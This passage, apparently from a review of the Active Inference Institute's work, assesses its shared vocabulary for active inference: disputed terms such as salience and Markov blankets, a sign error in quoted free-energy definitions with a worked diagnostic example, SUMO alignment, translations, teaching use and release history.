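Nobody outside the group appears to have published a model built with AEOS, although the group released the repository under CC0, which lets anyone reuse it without permission. When Ecosyste.ms last checked, in September 2025, eight people had bookmarked the repository and one had made a copy to work on.

A blog reposted the abstract by Friedman and colleagues within a week of publication, but only as an announcement. Joshi and Choudhury propose using active inference to match researchers with funders, including DAOs. This resembles the AEOS funding example, but Choudhury co-wrote the AEOS paper, so the proposal isn't evidence of independent interest.

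The nearest outside work is *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (2024), which formally models how individual scientists' observations and hypotheses become shared knowledge, and considers how a community can reach conclusions when its members have different information. It cites *Distributed Science*, a later paper that Friedman co-wrote. The citation shows some interest in the group's wider account of science, though not in AEOS itself. AEOS can name the scientists, papers and journals involved in forming shared knowledge, but it has no equations for how anyone's beliefs change.

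## A shared vocabulary for active inference, its translations and its use in teaching

AEOS leaves the mathematics of belief to active inference, a theory whose terms people sometimes use in different senses. In 2023, Aguirre and colleagues believed the Institute was making the first large-scale attempt to deal with this problem, by teaching people from every background and building an ontology of the theory's terms.

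"Salience", for example, has different meanings in vision science and active inference. Many vision scientists call a stimulus salient if its brightness, colour or movement tends to catch the eye, whatever the viewer is thinking. In active inference, salience is the epistemic value of looking somewhere, so it depends on what the viewer doesn't yet know. A warning light that has flashed every second for an hour still catches the eye, but it has hardly any salience in active inference because another look would tell the viewer nothing new. A psychologist who put a measure of how well the light catches the eye into an active inference model as its salience would wrongly predict that people keep looking at the light to learn something.

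### Disputed terms

The name of the theory causes similar trouble, because one passage in the vocabulary gives "active inference" two meanings. In the narrow sense, it covers only action, and revising beliefs is called "perceptual inference". In the broad sense, it covers both action and belief revision. The chemist with the odd assay reading performs active inference in both senses when she opens a fresh bottle, but only in the broad sense when she grows more suspicious of her reagent.

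The name "active inference" also covers both a design for software agents and a theory of how living things behave. Engineers can test the design against its rivals on a task such as steering a drone, but they would learn very little about living things if the drone crashed.

A deeper dispute concerns Markov blankets, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for networks of statistical variables. A variable's blanket is the set of other variables that, once known, make the rest of the network useless for predicting it. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues argued that active inference theorists had turned this tool into something else. They proposed "Pearl blanket" for the original, which is part of a model, and "Friston blanket" for what would be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. They warned that the scientific credibility of the first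 doesn't automatically extend to the second.

Suppose a simple weather model needs only today's air pressure and humidity to forecast tomorrow's rain. Those two variables are a Pearl blanket for the rain, but they aren't a physical surface around it. A cell membrane is a physical surface, but showing that it also makes the inside of the cell statistically independent of the outside takes further argument.

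Maxwell Ramstead, who defends the theory, disputed the distinction in his reply, *The Empire Strikes Back* (2022). He drew on instrumentalism, the view that a scientific model must be useful but needn't be literally true. On that view, a blanket drawn around a cell could also be part of the model.

The vocabulary has separate entries for "Markov blanket" and "Friston blanket", and the second contains the critics' case but not the reply to it. The disagreement also appears in *Ontology ~ Notes*, the project's page of discussion notes. One note has the example of a cell, with the membrane as its Markov blanket. Another is a question about how a physical boundary differs from "statistical insulation".

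### What an entry contains

In November 2024, the Active Inference Institute (2024) counted 440 terms in the live vocabulary:

| Group | Terms | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 65 | Central to learning and applying the theory |
| Supplemental | 301 | Possibly useful for particular models or situations |
| Entailed | 74 | Common words that may matter to the other terms |

An entry can include definitions, translations, discussion notes and a source. *Ontology Card*, one view of the database, links terms to publications. The Active Inference Institute also gives examples of correct and incorrect use, which can clear up confusions that a definition doesn't. "Surprisal", for instance, is the negative log-probability of an event. It would be correct to say that any particular five-card poker hand has a surprisal of about 14.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, but incorrect to say that the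 hand has no surprisal because the player doesn't feel surprised.

The definitions vary in quality. The entry for "belief" explains that the theory uses the word for a probability distribution, which needn't be a conscious opinion. This would help a beginner who has just read that cells have beliefs. But in at least one published version, the whole entry for "generalized free energy" is "Equation 14", without the equation. The entry for "ambiguity" includes part of an abstract about measuring image quality, which uses the word in an unrelated sense. Dozens of supplemental terms, including "prediction error" and "self-organization", have no definition.

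The discussion notes are also uneven. Only fourteen terms have any, and "active inference" isn't one of them. Some are valuable, though. According to several definitions, internal states generally don't influence sensory states. A contributor called Dave objects that a wine taster's brain seems to change how her smell receptors and olfactory centres respond as she searches for a flavour. If the receptors are sensory states, her internal states are influencing them directly.

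A modeller could treat the brain's signals to the receptors as active states, or draw the boundary further inside the brain. Either choice would preserve the rule, but they would lead to different models of the same taster. The notes don't specify which to use.

### A definition with the wrong sign

Most of the definitions are quoted from the literature. One definition under "free energy principle" incorrectly equates surprise with accuracy minus complexity. When beliefs follow Bayes' rule, surprise equals complexity minus accuracy.

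Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 0.5 probability that her patient has an infection. A test is positive for 0.9 of infected people and 0.1 of uninfected people. The patient tests positive, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of infection to 0.9. In nats:

- Accuracy = 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325
- Complexity = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368
- Surprise = −ln 0.5 = 0.693

Complexity minus accuracy is 0.693, which matches the surprise. The quoted definition gives −0.693, and the surprise of a test result can't be negative, because no probability is greater than 1.

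A program that made this mistake, choosing its beliefs by minimising accuracy minus complexity, would select the worst available explanation. Given this positive test, it would assign a probability of 1 to the patient being healthy, because that belief gives the lowest score, −2.996.

A reader could catch the error from two other entries in the vocabulary. The entry for "surprise" correctly defines it as a negative log-probability, and the entry for "evidence" equates log evidence with negative surprise. But a beginner who looks up only the free energy principle won't see either entry.

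The entry for "accuracy" has a similar fault. It defines accuracy as a kind of surprise, but accuracy has the opposite sign. In the doctor's case, the average surprise of the result under her beliefs is 0.325 and the accuracy is −0.325. *Ontology Card* links this entry to a paper on Friston's website, so quoting the theory's leading author wouldn't prevent every such error.

Collecting mistaken or loosely worded quotations makes sense, because readers will meet them in the literature. But the entries don't label any quotation as the definition the Institute adopts. The Institute could keep the passage about surprise and mark it as wrong, as it already does with incorrect examples of use.

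In a few cases the group has tried to settle a question. One contributor to *Ontology ~ Notes* asks whether epistemic and pragmatic value are the same as intrinsic and extrinsic value. A reply headed "From Karl", presumably Friston, lists intrinsic motivation, epistemic affordance and Bayesian surprise as other names for epistemic value.

However, the separate entry for "Bayesian surprise" repeats the definition of "uncertainty" word for word, although the two are different quantities. In the doctor's case, the Bayesian surprise of the positive test, which measures how far her beliefs moved, is 0.368, while her remaining uncertainty is 0.325. Someone who settles a term in the notes still has to correct the entries that use it.

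### Definitions in formal logic

The Institute's most ambitious plan is to express the vocabulary in the language of SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology. SUMO covers general concepts such as process, object and time. Its maintainers describe it in *Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO)* as the largest public formal ontology, and they have mapped it to all of WordNet, a large database of English words and their meanings.

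SUMO consists of statements in formal logic, so software can draw conclusions from them. The vocabulary already borrows SUMO's definition of conditional probability, a relation that takes a condition, an event and the probability of the event given the condition, in that order. For the doctor's test, the entries would be "the patient is infected", "the test is positive" and 0.9.

Aguirre and colleagues expected that a thorough version would help people find and fix gaps, and translate between human and computer languages. It could also expose contradictions, such as the conflict over whether "autonomous states" include sensory states. If someone entered both definitions and described a system with a sensory state, a reasoning program could derive that the state was both autonomous and not autonomous.

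With a few more rules, a program could also catch the sign error. For a discrete outcome such as a test result, surprise and complexity are never negative, and accuracy is never positive. So accuracy minus complexity can't be positive, and it can equal surprise only if both are zero.

The program could detect that two uses of "autonomous" conflict, but people would still have to agree on one definition or give the two uses different names.

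Using SUMO would also require classifying each kind of Markov blanket as physical or abstract, because SUMO divides everything into these two categories and nothing can be both. A Pearl blanket would have to be abstract, while a Friston blanket, if it exists, would presumably be physical. The vocabulary contains terms such as "abstract internal state" and "abstract generative model", which look like an early attempt to make this division, but most of them have no definition.

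As a first step, Douglass, Pease and colleagues (2024) matched active inference terms with SUMO entities in *Aligning Active Inference Ontology to SUMO*. Their group of fourteen included Friedman and Adam Pease, SUMO's technical editor. They call the result a "tentative alignment" and a scaffold for a rigorous mapping that they expected to follow. An alignment of this kind can record that a term in one ontology is close to a term in the other, but a program can't find a contradiction until someone also writes down what follows from each term.

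The Institute did similar work on a draft standard for the Spatial Web, a proposed network of places, devices and software agents. *Aligning Spatial Web Terms to SUMO* (2024) is a reference document for connecting the standard's terms to the same ontology. If both projects were finished, software that followed the standard could use SUMO to find the corresponding active inference terms. In November 2024, though, the Institute still described its formal work on the vocabulary as "steps towards" logical relationships among terms.

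### Thirteen languages

The Active Inference Institute lists the vocabulary in English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, Czech, Russian, Hebrew, Persian, Chinese, Japanese, Hindi and Turkish. Volunteers can contribute and review entries, and the institute reports that they added more translations in 2024. Its account doesn't describe a procedure for checking translations or give the share of terms available in each language.

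Translations need checking because a translator often has to choose a meaning that the English entry leaves open. "Affordance," for example, is hard to translate. The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun from the verb "afford" to describe the possibilities for action that an environment offers an animal. A chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a newborn. A French translator could write *possibilité d'action*, which fits Gibson's meaning well.

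But active inference researchers also write about "epistemic affordance", meaning epistemic value, a quantity that can be calculated. A French reader wouldn't learn that from *possibilité d'action épistémique*. The translator could instead borrow the English word, as many French authors do. This avoids a misleading translation, but a beginner would still need the term explained.

A single translated word therefore isn't enough for a term like this. Translators would need to know which sense each English passage uses, so better English definitions would make their work easier. Translators may also find problems that English speakers miss. If volunteers working in five languages all need two words for "affordance", the English entry should probably be split.

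### Use in teaching and research

The Institute's textbook group began in 2022 with *Active Inference*, by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, and had run seven cohorts by November 2024. In 2023, the physicist Chris Fields taught a six-week course on physics as information processing, and five other organisers ran a twelve-week course on active inference in the social sciences. Aguirre and colleagues counted more than 370 livestreams by August of that year, including textbook sessions and workshops.

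They list the vocabulary alongside these as an educational service, and the Active Inference Institute names introducing new learners as one of its main functions. Neither account describes how a textbook group typically uses the entries in a session. Teaching has also supplied material for the vocabulary. The entry for "enactivism" quotes the Institute's 2021 symposium with Friston and gives the passage's timestamps in the recording.

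There is no good measure of how much learners benefit. Aguirre and colleagues proposed tracking course enrolment, completion rates and how often people find and resolve inconsistencies in the Institute's documentation. Neither they nor the 2024 account gives results that isolate the vocabulary's effect. Even a high completion rate wouldn't show that students had learned to distinguish the two meanings of "salience".

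Teachers could test the vocabulary directly and inexpensively by giving two similar groups the same short papers, letting only one group consult it, and asking both what each author meant by "salience" or "active inference". They could then see whether it helped and which entries misled people.

The clearest use of the vocabulary in research is a 2022 literature analysis by Knight, Cordes and Friedman. They used the vocabulary's terms in an automated analysis of papers on active inference and the free energy principle, and annotated hundreds of papers by hand. A fixed list of terms makes it easy to repeat the search on new papers.

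But a word search doesn't distinguish between the senses of a term. It would count the narrow and broad senses of "active inference" together, and might treat "salience" in a vision paper as evidence of a shared concept. The entailed terms would cause more false matches, because they apparently include words such as "tree", "play" and "current". To study how meanings differ between fields, researchers would need to label the sense of each term in a sample of passages.

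The vocabulary could also help people who write software. The Active Inference Institute lists using the vocabulary to build models with Active Blockference as an area of development. In 2023, Jakub Smékal and Friedman addressed a related problem with Generalized Notation Notation, a way of representing active inference models so that people in different fields can understand them. Two authors may use the same letter for different variables or different letters for the same variable. Linking each variable to a vocabulary entry would reveal these differences if each entry had one clear definition.

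### The live version and the stored releases

Volunteers edit the live version of the vocabulary on Coda, a platform for shared documents, and the Institute stores occasional releases on GitHub. When Ecosyste.ms last checked the GitHub repository, in September 2025, the latest change was the fifth release, from 25 May 2023. Eleven people had bookmarked the repository and one had copied it. A separate Ecosyste.ms record lists only three events in the preceding year, all of them people choosing to follow the project.

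These figures make the project look less active than it was. The Active Inference Institute reports that during 2024 volunteers discussed terms and added translations, examples, counterexamples and connections on the live version. But the long gap between releases means researchers must cite either the fifth release, with definitions from 2023, or a live page whose text may change. A new release each year would solve this with little extra work.

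The vocabulary shows few signs of activity in 2026. In January, the Active Inference Institute announced that a new textbook group on Sanjeev Namjoshi's *Fundamentals of Active Inference* would start in March. Its *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports that the group was meeting every week. Neither newsletter mentions the vocabulary, though the new textbook would be a good opportunity to compare the book's definitions with the existing entries.

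People around the Institute are still defining terms in other projects. The May newsletter describes an ontology that Maria Svet developed for a kind of defensive speech, with software that uses it to analyse dialogue. It also announces a paper by Friedman on active inference with its own notation glossary. Software regenerates the glossary and the manuscript together, and links the paper's claims to simulations and to proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. This should help keep terms consistent within the paper, but readers comparing it with another author's work will still need to know whether the two use the same words in the same way.
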